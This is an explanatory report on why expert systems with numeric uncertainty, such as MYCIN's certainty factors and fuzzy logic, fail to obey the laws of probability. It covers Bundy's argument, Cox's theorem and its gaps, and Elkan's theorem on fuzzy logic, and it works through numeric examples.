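# Why it is hard to make expert systems with numeric uncertainty obey the laws of probability

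## Expert systems and the numbers attached to their rules

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions in a specialist field from knowledge supplied by human experts, usually as if-then rules. The best-known examples date from the mid-1960s to the 1980s, when research groups wrote programs to identify infections, judge mineral prospects and work out the structure of molecules. Most of the rules that doctors and geologists could offer had exceptions. Many builders therefore attached a number to each rule and fact to show how reliable it was, and gave the program fixed formulas for calculating a number for each conclusion.

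A probability seems the obvious choice for the number attached to a rule. Programs could already work out easily whether "A and B" is true from the truth or falsity of A and B alone. But Alan Bundy (2013), in *Incidence Calculus*, a paper that first appeared in 1985, argued that no arithmetic on the numbers alone can do the same for probabilities. The probability of "A and B" also depends on how the two propositions are related.

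### A rule and what a program does with it

Most of this debate concerns MYCIN, a system developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had taken up computing, wrote it for his dissertation with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. A doctor at a terminal answered questions about a patient with an infection, and the program worked out which organisms were probably causing it and recommended drugs against them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a program into two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of the field, and an inference engine, the general procedure that applies them.

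Slightly simplified, one rule in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reads: if the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (.7) that it is a streptococcus. The part before "then" is the premise, and the part after it is the conclusion. The .7 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN uses for how far evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. Positive values count in favour of the hypothesis, negative values count against it, and zero means either no evidence or evidence that balances out.

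A second rule uses the conclusion of this one. If the culture came from the throat and the organism is a streptococcus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism does not belong to the subtype called group D. To determine the subtype, MYCIN's engine works backwards from that goal, finds the throat rule, and checks its two conditions. It has no rule for inferring where a culture came from, so it asks the doctor. It also asks whether the laboratory has identified the organism. If the doctor does not know, the engine looks for rules that infer identity, finds the streptococcus rule, and checks the stain, the shape and the pattern of growth in turn. It then works forwards through the two rules, using fixed formulas to combine the .7, the .8 and any doubt the doctor expressed into a certainty factor for the final conclusion.

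A diagram of these rules has an arrow for each rule, with the rule's number beside it. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* calls this diagram an inference network. MYCIN's engine assembled a new network for each patient from the rules that applied, rather than using one its builders had drawn in advance. An expert who added a rule did not have to specify how it related to the others. The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

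### Why the rules needed numbers

DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that inferred molecular structures from chemical measurements, had managed with rules that either held or did not, but medical rules were less definite. MYCIN's builders recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that Cohen and Axline kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Several rules might also bear on one hypothesis, some for it and some against, so the program had to try them all and weigh the results instead of stopping at the first that succeeded.

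How the builders drew knowledge from the experts mattered as much. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that they found it useless to ask a physician for everything he knew. They succeeded by going through difficult cases and having the physician justify each decision, which produced small, separate "nuggets" of knowledge. Each nugget became a rule. Physicians could read the rule, criticise it and see how it affected the program's conclusions, and nobody had to worry about the order of the rules. This way of working was very well suited to a number that was attached to a single rule and stayed the same when other rules were added.

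The group first planned to use ordinary probabilities between 0 and 1 and combine them by Bayes' theorem, as most diagnostic programs of the time did. It abandoned that plan for reasons that require a little probability theory to understand.

### The probability behind the dispute

Three yes-or-no propositions about an organism might be that it is a streptococcus, that it grows in chains, and that it came from a throat. They can be true or false in eight combinations, and a joint distribution assigns a probability to each combination. The eight probabilities must add up to 1, so any seven determine the eighth. In general, specifying a joint distribution over n yes-or-no propositions takes 2^n - 1 numbers.

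A complete joint distribution can be used to calculate any probability involving its propositions. The probability of a sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which the sentence is true. Three propositions yield 256 sentences that differ in meaning, and seven numbers are enough to calculate all their probabilities. But the count of numbers needed grows exponentially with the number of propositions. In 1975, MYCIN used 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or the shape of an organism. If each had been a single yes-or-no question, the joint distribution would have needed about 37 billion billion numbers.

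The conditional probability of H given E, written p(H|E), is the probability of "H and E" divided by the probability of E. Some invented figures for 1,000 organisms show how it works:

| | Grows in chains | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptococcus | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Something else | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Before anyone looks at how the organisms grow, the probability of streptococcus is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Of the 240 organisms that grow in chains, 160 are streptococci, so growth in chains raises the probability to two-thirds.

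Bayes' theorem reaches the same answer by a route that suits rules better. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

O(H|E) = [p(E|H) / p(E|not H)] × O(H)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here 80% of streptococci grow in chains and 10% of other organisms do, so the ratio is 8. The odds beforehand are 200 to 800, or 1/4. Multiplying these odds by 8 gives odds of 2, or a probability of two-thirds, as in the table.

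The result depends heavily on the starting odds. In a hospital where only one organism in fifty is a streptococcus, the same likelihood ratio of 8 yields a probability of about .14. A rule of the form "if it grows in chains, conclude streptococcus with probability two-thirds" would be right in the first hospital but badly wrong in this one.

The probability of two-thirds is correct only while growth in chains is the only evidence. Suppose a second test has a likelihood ratio of 5 when taken by itself. Multiplying again gives odds of 10 and a probability of about .91. This step is valid if the two findings are conditionally independent, both given streptococcus and given its absence. That means that once we know whether the organism is streptococcus, learning one finding does not change the probability of the other. Otherwise, the right multiplier is the likelihood ratio of the second test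 among organisms that grow in chains. That ratio could well be 1, if chain-forming organisms that are not streptococci pass the second test as often as chain-forming streptococci do, and the probability would then stay at two-thirds. A program that has only the separate ratios of 8 and 5 cannot work out the right multiplier.

### Why builders in the 1970s avoided Bayes

Diagnostic programs that did use Bayes' theorem avoided the huge table by making two assumptions, which Heckerman lists. The first is that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them is true. The second is that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given each hypothesis. The method became known, unkindly, as "idiot Bayes". For ten candidate diseases and twenty yes-or-no findings, the two assumptions reduce the numbers needed from more than ten million to 209.

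Patients do not always fit the assumptions that they have only one disease and that their findings are independent given the diagnosis. They can have two infections at once, and MYCIN had to allow several diagnoses to be true of one person. Findings with a common cause tend to appear together even when the diagnosis is known. Heckerman grants that the assumptions made it practical to build expert systems at all, but judges them often inaccurate and says that the certainty factor was an attempt to avoid them. A later commentary, *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), gives the same motive. Barclay Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), pointed to several other medical projects of the early 1970s that had also moved away from Bayes' theorem, either to other statistical techniques or to methods without probability.

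In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) accepted that a reasoning program would eventually have to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence. They argued that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign such numbers, so a formalism that required the numbers could not express what people actually know. They also saw no clear way to assign probabilities to sentences containing "all" or "some" that would match how strongly anyone actually believed those sentences.

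This point about missing data is serious, but it applies to certainty factors nearly as much as to probabilities. A physician who has no statistics from which to estimate p(H|E) has none from which to derive a .7 either. Certainty factors did require less of the expert, who had to supply only one number per rule. In an internal memo in January 1976, Shortliffe set out five alternative versions of the scheme and argued for careful consideration of one that would also have used the prior probability of each hypothesis. The group never built it, because time was short, the program was already performing well, and some members preferred a calculus that needed one number per rule to a sounder one that needed two or more.

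The builders of expert systems probably cared most about being able to add rules one at a time. Under Bayes' theorem, adding a finding means considering how it depends on every finding already in the program, and the answer may change what the old rules should contribute. The builders wanted each rule to keep its number whatever else the knowledge base contained, just as a rule of logic stays valid when others are added. MYCIN's certainty factors were designed to work this way, though Heckerman later showed that the formulas for combining them introduce independence assumptions of their own.

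### What Bundy meant by "purely numeric"

Bundy described the common pattern of these schemes in general terms. The designer assigns numbers to the axioms, which in an expert system are its facts and rules. The designer also assigns an arithmetic function to each rule of inference. Whenever the program derives a new sentence, the function computes a number for it from the numbers of the sentences it came from. Bundy called any such mechanism purely numeric, and discussed four schemes as his examples:

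- MYCIN, with its certainty factors.
- PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration from the research institute SRI, which attached likelihood ratios to the links of an inference network.
- Fuzzy logic, Lotfi Zadeh's system for imprecise concepts such as "adequate", in which a statement can hold to a degree.
- Dempster-Shafer theory, which can give a sentence a range of probability in place of a single value.

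The numbers mean different things in the four schemes and run over different scales, but all four schemes fit Bundy's definition, which depends on what the program keeps about a sentence after processing it. In each scheme, the program keeps one or two numbers and no record of how the sentence is connected with others. MYCIN fits the definition even though its builders distinguished certainty factors somewhat from probabilities and had doctors enter their confidence as a whole number from -10 to 10, partly to discourage the comparison.

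Whether the numbers need to be probabilities depends on their use. Bundy allowed that they need no further meaning if a program only has to rank some options. In his counterexample, a surgeon considering a dangerous operation has to know whether the leading diagnosis is very probably correct or only the most likely of several improbable ones, in which case it would be wiser to order more tests. A ranking doesn't show which is true. MYCIN's factors were particularly unsuited to this question because many of them combined likelihood with how harmful a mistake would be. For instance, the experts had raised the weight of *Pseudomonas* because that bacterium often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A high number might therefore mean that an infection was probable or that missing it would be dangerous.

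Bundy wanted numbers that a surgeon could read as probabilities. He also wanted the connectives "and", "or" and "not" to be truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. The paper's abstract makes the defensible claim that a purely numeric mechanism cannot both have truth-functional connectives and obey the laws of probability. In one passage, Bundy went further and wrote that the connectives cannot be truth-functional for any purely numeric measure. Taken literally, that is too strong, because fuzzy logic has truth-functional connectives by design. In its usual form, it gives "A and B" the smaller of the values of A and B.

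## The properties a probabilistic reasoner must satisfy

In *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (1986), Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz listed seven properties that they thought any measure of belief should have. They used a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox to argue that a measure with all seven must be a probability, or a probability on a different scale. A designer who prefers another scheme, such as one that uses fuzzy logic's rule for "and", therefore has to give up or change at least one of the seven.

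### The seven properties

In the list below, Q|e is the degree of belief that a person with background knowledge e has in a proposition Q. The everyday examples are invented.

1. Clarity: every proposition has a definition precise enough that an all-knowing observer could say whether it is true. "Tomorrow will be a nice day" fails, because two people who knew tomorrow's weather in full could still disagree about it.
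2. Scalar continuity: a single real number is necessary and sufficient to represent a degree of belief, and it can vary continuously between certain falsehood and certain truth. A forecaster who will say only that the chance of rain is "between 20% and 70%" breaks this property.
3. Completeness: a person can assign a degree of belief to any well-defined proposition. Somebody who refuses to give any number for whether a stranger on the bus owns a piano breaks it.
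4. Context dependency: the belief in a proposition can depend on the belief in others. A neighbour breaks it by staying exactly as sure that the house next door is empty after hearing voices inside.
5. Hypothetical conditioning: some function F gives the belief in "Q and R" from the belief in Q and the belief in R on the assumption that Q is true. In symbols, QR|e = F(Q|e, R|Qe). F is continuous, and it increases when either belief increases and the other stays the same. Suppose a cricketer becomes surer that it will rain and remains just as sure that rain would stop the match. The cricketer breaks this property by becoming less sure that it will rain and the match will stop.
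6. Complementarity: the belief in "not Q" depends only on the belief in Q, and falls continuously as that belief rises. An employer breaks it by reading a reference and becoming more confident both that the applicant is honest and that the applicant is dishonest.
7. Consistency: a person believes logically equivalent propositions equally. A patient who accepts that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, but doubts that 10 out of 100 die, breaks it.

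### How the two rules of probability follow

Cox published his theorem in 1946 and expanded it into a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), which took complementarity and hypothetical conditioning as its two axioms. He illustrated hypothetical conditioning with the traveller Sir John Maundeville, who wrote that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. A reader who relies on Sir John's word must first believe that he wrote from memory and not from fancy; then, assuming that he did, that his memory was sound; and, assuming both, that he or his informants had really identified the Ark.

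Call these three successive beliefs x, y and z. The reader can combine the first two and then bring in z, or combine the last two and then bring in x. Both routes lead to a belief in the same conjunction, so they must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. If F took the average of its two inputs, for example, beliefs of .8, .4 and .4 would give .5 by one route and .6 by the other. Multiplication passes. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, set out the proof that nothing essentially different does. If F is continuous and strictly increasing and satisfies the equation for all values, there is a way of rescaling beliefs, w, that keeps them in the same order and turns F into multiplication:

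w(QR|e) = w(Q|e) × w(R|Qe)

This is the product rule of probability, and Bayes' theorem follows from it. The rescaling only changes the units. For example, a program that rated beliefs from 0 to 100 and combined them by the formula xy/100 would still be using the product rule. Cox compared this choice of scale to describing the steepness of a staircase either by its angle or by the ratio of a step's height to its width.

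The rule for "not" comes from a second equation. Let S(x) be the rescaled belief in a proposition's negation when the rescaled belief in the proposition itself is x. Denying a proposition twice restores it, so S(S(x)) = x. Now let y be the belief that it will rain, and x the belief that it will rain and the match will go ahead. There are two ways to work out the belief that it will rain and the match will not go ahead:

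- Start with rain, which has belief y. Given rain, the belief that the match goes ahead is x/y, so the belief that it does not is S(x/y). The product is y × S(x/y).
- Start by denying "rain and a match", which gives S(x). Given that denial, the belief in no rain is S(y)/S(x), so the belief in rain is S(S(y)/S(x)). The product is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

The two products must be equal. The last adjustment to the scale is to raise every value to the same power, chosen so that any proposition exactly as credible as its negation has the value 1/2. On that scale, the only continuous decreasing function that satisfies both equations is S(x) = 1 - x. This is the sum rule, under which the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

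The conclusion depends on the assumptions about F. Van Horn considered nine combinations of beliefs that might be used to calculate the belief in "A and B", and ruled out five. He admitted that he had no completely compelling reason for choosing Cox's version over the other three, apart from its simplicity and intuitive appeal. He also pointed out that F must be strictly increasing. If F can stay level while one of its inputs rises, taking the smaller input also satisfies the requirements, but the result is not a probability.

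### A gap in the proof

The proof needs the equation for F to hold for all x, y and z, but Cox's argument about the two routes establishes it only for values that occur as successive beliefs about some chain of propositions. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published in 1999) shows that this difference matters when there are finitely many possibilities.

Halpern's example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three, each with a weight. Nearly all the beliefs are ordinary probabilities calculated from these weights. The exception is that whenever the whole last group is still possible, a tiny amount δ moves from the group's first member to its second. Each group then fixes one value of F, shown here with the weights reduced to their simplest form:

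| Weights in the group | Beliefs to combine | Value F must give |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 and 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 and 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 and 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 and 5/19 | (3 - δ)/19 |

Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives different results depending on the order. Starting with the first pair gives 3/11 and then 3/19, while starting with the last pair gives 5/19 and then (3 - δ)/19. Because the results differ, no rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet the example satisfies all of Cox's basic requirements, because no chain of propositions in it has those three successive beliefs. The combining function F can even be smooth and strictly increasing for beliefs above zero. Halpern noted that the version of Cox's theorem used by Horvitz and colleagues fails for the same reason.

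The mathematician Jeff Paris had already supplied a missing assumption in 1994, now called density. It requires that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there is a chain of propositions whose successive degrees of belief come as close to those numbers as one likes. Density makes the proof work, but it requires infinitely many propositions. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, objected that a theorem with this assumption does not cover even the roll of two dice. Density also excludes any scale with a fixed number of grades, such as MYCIN's whole numbers from -10 to 10.

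In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern examined several repairs. One adds endless tosses of a fair coin to the problem, so that every degree of belief occurs somewhere. Another requires the same F and S to apply in every problem, so that a large family of finite problems together supplies the necessary values. A third assumes that the equations hold for all numbers. Halpern conceded that Cox had made this assumption in 1946, as Paul Snow had pointed out, but he thought it hard to justify for degrees of belief that nobody holds.

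Van Horn defended density by arguing that a logic of belief should work for any problem, just as ordinary logic does. He added that even one finite set of propositions allows infinitely many states of knowledge. For example, if someone knows only that a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right-angled triangle, the strength of their belief that it lies on the vertical side should change smoothly with the triangle's shape. This seems a good answer for anyone designing a general method of reasoning, but it does not show that the theorem holds for a single problem with fixed information.

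Terenin and Draper replaced density with the requirement that the theory remain consistent when the same event happens again, which does cover the dice. In *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, Surace (2026) treated every finite set of statements as part of a larger set and required the statements' values to be coherent between the two. Surace derived values that add up over mutually exclusive statements, as probabilities do, but needed a further condition to rule out negative and complex values. That condition concerns what happens when only part of the set is considered.

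Other recent writers still state the theorem in its simple form. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, and *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) relies on the theorem in a debate about proof in court. Halpern's example is a reason to be careful with such statements, but it gives little support to alternatives to probability, because the beliefs in it differ from ordinary probabilities only by the tiny amount δ. Halpern did not suggest abandoning probability.

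### Four ways to depart from probability

Horvitz and colleagues sorted alternatives to probability into four classes by how they depart from the seven properties. A generalization drops or weakens a property, while a specialization adds or strengthens one. A self-inconsistent scheme has properties that contradict each other. A substitution replaces one property with another and fits none of the other three classes.

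Horvitz and colleagues classed one version of fuzzy logic as a generalization of probability because it weakens the requirement of clarity. Zadeh gave the example of finding the probability of drawing a large ball from an urn that holds approximately n balls of various sizes, several of them large. Probabilists answer that a vague statement can always be replaced by uncertainty about a precise one. Van Horn suggested replacing "Jim is tall" with "Mary said that Jim is tall", which is definitely true or false and is still evidence about his height. Horvitz and colleagues thought vagueness does the most harm when much is at stake, as when a doctor tells a patient that cancer is "somewhat likely" and that patients "usually" survive the operation.

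Another version of fuzzy logic treats the degree to which a proposition belongs to the set of true propositions as a degree of belief. Horvitz and colleagues classed this as a substitution because it replaces hypothetical conditioning with a rule that assigns "A and B" the smaller of the values for A and B.

Dempster-Shafer theory gives each proposition two numbers, a belief and a plausibility, and so seems to break scalar continuity and complementarity. Horvitz and colleagues traced both departures to the theory's weaker form of completeness, which lets a person decline to assign a degree of belief to some well-defined propositions. They therefore called the theory a generalization. In their example, which comes from the theory's co-founder Glenn Shafer, Fred speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly the other 20%. When Fred says that the streets are slippery, the theory gives that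 proposition a belief of .8 and a plausibility of 1.

A probabilist needs two more numbers, which can change the answer considerably: how likely slippery streets were beforehand, and how often Fred is right when careless. If both are .5, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of .9 that the streets are slippery. If slippery streets had a probability of only .1 beforehand, it gives .5, well below the Dempster-Shafer belief.

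Philippe Smets, who developed a version of this theory, argued that a person can come to believe A more strongly without believing "not A" any less. Van Horn (1999), in *Re: About Cox approach*, replied that evidence for A is always evidence against "not A", but concluded that he and Smets meant different things by "degree of belief". On a single scale, zero belief in "not A" means that A is certain, whereas in Smets's theory it may mean only that nothing yet supports "not A".

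Horvitz and colleagues found that MYCIN's original definition of certainty factors contradicts its formula for combining evidence. Under the definition, a factor of .5 moves the probability of a hypothesis halfway from its current value to 1, and a factor of -.5 moves it halfway to 0. If a hypothesis starts at .5 and the positive factor is applied first, its probability rises to .75 and then falls to .375. If the negative factor is applied first, it falls to .25 and then rises to .625. The formula gives a total factor of zero in either order, which would leave the probability at .5. Heckerman later revised the definition to remove the contradiction. The revised model is a specialization of probability theory, because it agrees with the theory but assumes conditional independence.

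### Can one probability distribution represent ignorance?

Completeness is the property that critics of probability have most reason to reject. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, set three requirements of their own for a program that reasons with rules that have exceptions:

- It must separate general knowledge, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, from the facts of the case at hand.
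- It must represent partial ignorance without bias, so that the result does not depend on how someone happens to describe and count the possibilities.
- It must be able to withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. A program that hears that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, and should give up that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

Dubois and Prade found that classical logic handles partial ignorance well but fails the other two requirements. Bayesian probability meets those two. It represents general knowledge as conditional probabilities, so the probability of flying can be high given "bird" and low given "penguin". But Dubois and Prade argued that a single probability distribution cannot represent partial ignorance.

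Equally unknown propositions cannot all have the same probability. Suppose someone knows only that exactly one of Ann, Bob and Carol broke a window. "Ann did it" and "Ann did not do it" are both unknown, so if all unknown propositions had the same probability, each of these two would have probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to Bob and 1/2 to Carol, and the three suspects' probabilities add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

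The mathematics is correct, but a Bayesian can reject the premise. "Ann or Bob did it" is true whenever "Ann did it" is true, so it is at least as credible, even to someone who knows nothing about the suspects. That person can give it a higher probability without claiming to know any more about them.

Shafer had raised a related problem about whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about the question might give "life" and "no life" a probability of 1/2 each. But if the same person listed three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets) and gave them equal probabilities, the probability of life would be only 1/3. Van Horn replied that the two lists express different knowledge, because the longer one assumes that life needs a planet. Without that assumption, the list would have a fourth possibility, life without planets, and with equal probabilities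 the probability of life would again be 1/2.

This reply removes the contradiction, but an ignorant person must still decide which list to use. Van Horn acknowledged that statisticians had many methods for choosing a distribution to represent ignorance and did not generally agree on which was right. He still preferred a single number because it is simpler and lets a person choose the action with the best expected result. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, argued that belief functions, the measures used in Dempster-Shafer theory, also had basic difficulties representing incomplete knowledge.

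Dubois and Prade answered that holding a belief is different from deciding how to bet. A gambler who knows a die very well and one who has never seen it might both give each face a probability of 1/6, so those probabilities do not show which gambler knows more. Bayesians can express the difference by assigning probabilities to the ways the die might be weighted, but Dubois and Prade doubted that people can supply such numbers.

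How much it matters to distinguish ignorance from a well-founded probability of 1/2 depends on the program's job. Bundy's surgeon has to decide whether to operate and needs a definite estimate of the risk. A program that reports how much the evidence has established has a better reason to keep the two separate.

Horvitz and colleagues divided reasoning under uncertainty into choosing the relevant propositions and the relations between them, assigning initial beliefs, and working out consistent beliefs from there. The seven properties govern only the last of these tasks. They can be used to show that someone's beliefs about life around Sirius contradict each other, but not to decide whether the list of possibilities should mention planets.

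## Why two numbers do not fix the probability of "A and B"

Cox's rule for "A and B" combines the belief in A with the belief in B assuming that A is true. A purely numeric mechanism has only the separate beliefs in A and in B. No formula can calculate the belief in "A and B" from those two numbers alone, as an example with a single coin proves.

### A proof with one coin

Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone can look. Let P be the sentence "the coin landed heads". P and "not P" each have probability 1/2. Bundy compared two compound sentences built from these parts. "P and P" means the same as P, so its probability is 1/2. "P and not P" cannot be true, so its probability is 0.

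A program with a truth-functional "and" applies a single function, f, to the probabilities of the two parts. For both of these sentences it must calculate f(1/2, 1/2), so it gives them the same probability, and at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

Adding a check for repeated letters, so that the program treats "P and P" as a special case, would not help much, because sentences that are worded differently can be just as closely related. "The coin landed heads" and "the tails side is face down" are always true together. To catch every such pair, the program would need information about how its sentences are related, and one number per sentence does not contain that information.

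The probabilities of A and B do not fix the probability of "A or B" either. If P and "not P" each have probability 1/2, then "P or P" has probability 1/2, but "P or not P" has probability 1. The probability of A does fix the probability of "not A", which is always 1 minus the probability of A.

### What the two probabilities leave open

Suppose A has probability a and B has probability b. "A and B" cannot be more probable than either part, so its probability is at most the smaller of a and b. There is also a lower limit. The probability of "A or B" is a + b minus the probability of "A and B", and it cannot exceed 1. Together these facts give:

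max(0, a + b - 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

The probability of "A and B" can take any value in this range. If A and B each have probability .9, the range is narrow, from .8 to .9, but if each has probability 1/2, it runs from 0 to 1/2. If either sentence is certainly true or certainly false, the range shrinks to a single value, so "and" causes no difficulty in ordinary logic, where every sentence has the value 0 or 1.

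The range widens as a program joins more sentences with "and". If a rule has ten conditions, each with probability .9, the probability that all ten hold could be as high as .9. It could also be 0, because each condition might fail in a different tenth of the cases.

The table near the start of this report covers 1,000 invented organisms, of which 200 are streptococci and 240 grow in chains. Those two totals are compatible with any number of chain-forming streptococci from 0 to 200, so the table's figure of 160 cannot be worked out from them.

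Bundy expressed the missing information as a correlation, c(A, B), which can vary between -1 and 1:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B) + c(A, B) × √[p(A) × p(not A) × p(B) × p(not B)]

The first product is the correct answer when A and B are independent, and the rest of the formula corrects it when they are not. For two sentences with probability 1/2, the formula reduces to 1/4 + c/4. P has a correlation of 1 with itself and -1 with "not P", so "P and P" has probability 1/2 and "P and not P" has probability 0. For the organisms, the first product is .048, and a correlation of about .66 raises the result to .16.

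Storing a correlation for every pair of sentences would still not be enough. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and consider four sentences:

- A: the first coin landed heads.
- B: the second coin landed heads.
- C: the coins match.
- D: the coins differ.

A, B, C and D each have probability 1/2. Any two of A, B and C are independent, and so are any two of A, B and D. A program that stored only single probabilities and pairwise correlations would store the same numbers for both trios. Yet "A and B and C" has probability 1/4, and "A and B and D" has probability 0. The program would need further numbers for conjunctions of three sentences and for conjunctions of four, and the complete set amounts to the joint distribution.

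### The dependence hidden in each rule

Designers of numeric mechanisms had several formulas for "and" to choose from. Fuzzy logic normally uses the minimum, and MYCIN also took the smallest value among the conditions in a rule's premise. Another option is to multiply the values. A third rule, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two values and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative. The coin shows where each one works:

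| | "P and P" | "P and not P" | Heads on two separate coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Minimum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Product | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule is right in exactly one column, because each implicitly assumes a particular relationship between the two sentences. The minimum assumes that they overlap as much as possible, so that the less probable one is never true without the other, as with "she is over 60" and "she is over 40". The product assumes that they are independent. Łukasiewicz's rule assumes that they overlap as little as possible, as with "his blood group is A" and "his blood group is O". For the chain-forming streptococci, the three rules give .2, .048 and 0, but the correct figure is .16.

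A designer cannot choose one of these assumptions and apply it everywhere. Suppose A has probability .3, B has probability .4, and they overlap as much as possible. Then A is never true without B, so "A and not B" has probability 0. But the minimum rule gives "A and not B" the smaller of .3 and .6, which is .3. A program that uses the rule for both conjunctions makes contradictory assumptions about A and B.

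The other two rules fail when a sentence is combined with itself. If A has the value a, "A and A" should have the value a too. The product rule gives it a × a, which equals a only if a is 0 or 1. Łukasiewicz's rule gives it 2a - 1, or 0 if that is negative, which also equals a only if a is 0 or 1.

### Elkan's theorem

In 1993 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, turned the trouble with the minimum into a theorem and started a heated dispute about fuzzy logic. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, gave a revised version, which a journal printed with replies from 22 other researchers. It starts from four postulates about t(A), the degree of truth of a sentence A:

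- t(A and B) is the smaller of t(A) and t(B).
- t(A or B) is the larger of t(A) and t(B).
- t(not A) is 1 - t(A).
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same degree of truth.

Elkan then wrote "if A then B" in two ways, as "not (A and not B)" and as "B or (not A and not B)". In ordinary logic they are equivalent, since both are false if A is true and B is false, and both are true in every other case.

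Now suppose t(A) is .3 and t(B) is .4. Then "not B" has the value .6, "A and not B" has the value .3, and "not (A and not B)" has the value .7. In the equivalent sentence, "B or (not A and not B)", "not A" has the value .7 and "not B" has the value .6, so "not A and not B" has the value .6. Joining this to B with "or" leaves the value at .6. The two equivalent sentences therefore have different values, which the fourth postulate forbids.

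The same clash occurs whenever t(A) < t(B) < t(not A). Swapping A and B, or replacing either with its negation, extends the clash to every pair of values except those that are equal or add up to 1. So if one sentence has the value .3, every other sentence must have either .3 or .7. If any sentence has the value 1, every other sentence must have either 1 or 0, as in ordinary logic.

Klir and Yuan objected that the proof uses eight equivalences, while only one appears in the theorem. Elkan answered that A and B stand for any sentences, including negated ones. On that reading, the one equivalence covers all eight cases and the proof works.

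Dubois and Prade had already published a more general result, which Elkan quoted. It covers any continuous functions for the connectives, not just the minimum and maximum, but assumes that all the equivalences of classical logic hold. Every sentence must then have the value 0 or 1, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by choosing different continuous functions.

Suppose a function f computes the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B alone, and its result never falls when one of those values rises. Then every sentence must have the value 0 or 1. Take any sentence and its negation, and call the lower of their values x and the higher y. Joining the lower-valued sentence to itself with "and" must leave its value unchanged, so f(x, x) = x. Raising one input from x to y cannot lower the result, so f(x, y) is at least x. But f(x, y) is the value of a sentence joined to its own negation,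 which is a contradiction and has the value 0. So x must be 0, and y must be 1 because it is the value of the negation of a completely false sentence.

### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Fuzzy logicians replied that they had never accepted Elkan's equivalence. Ruspini and Zadeh both traced it to the law of excluded middle, which says that "B or not B" is always true. By rules that fuzzy logic does accept, Elkan's first sentence becomes "B or not A", and the second becomes "(B or not A) and (B or not B)". In the example, "B or not A" has the value .7 but "B or not B" has only .6, so the second sentence has the minimum of the two, .6. The sentences are equivalent only if "B or not B" is treated as completely true.

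Elkan pointed out that giving up this law does not by itself prevent the collapse. Intuitionistic logic, a stricter system that some mathematicians prefer, also lacks the law, but requiring fuzzy logic to obey its equivalences still causes the collapse. Ruspini answered that "not" has a different meaning in intuitionistic logic, so its equivalences are no more binding on fuzzy logic than the classical ones.

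Fuzzy logicians had a good reason to reject the law. Dubois, Prade and Smets gave the example of a person who is 1.75 metres tall and might count as tall to degree .5 and as not tall to degree .5. Taking the minimum of the two degrees gives "tall and not tall" the value .5. This is not obviously a mistake, because the person's height is known and the person is a borderline case of "tall".

De Silva and Attikiouzel described a case in which the same arithmetic gives an absurd result. A plane carrying John Doe has crashed in a remote place, and there is no news of survivors. Someone might give "John Doe is alive" the value .5. "John Doe is dead" then also has the value .5, and so does "John Doe is both dead and alive", which everybody knows is false.

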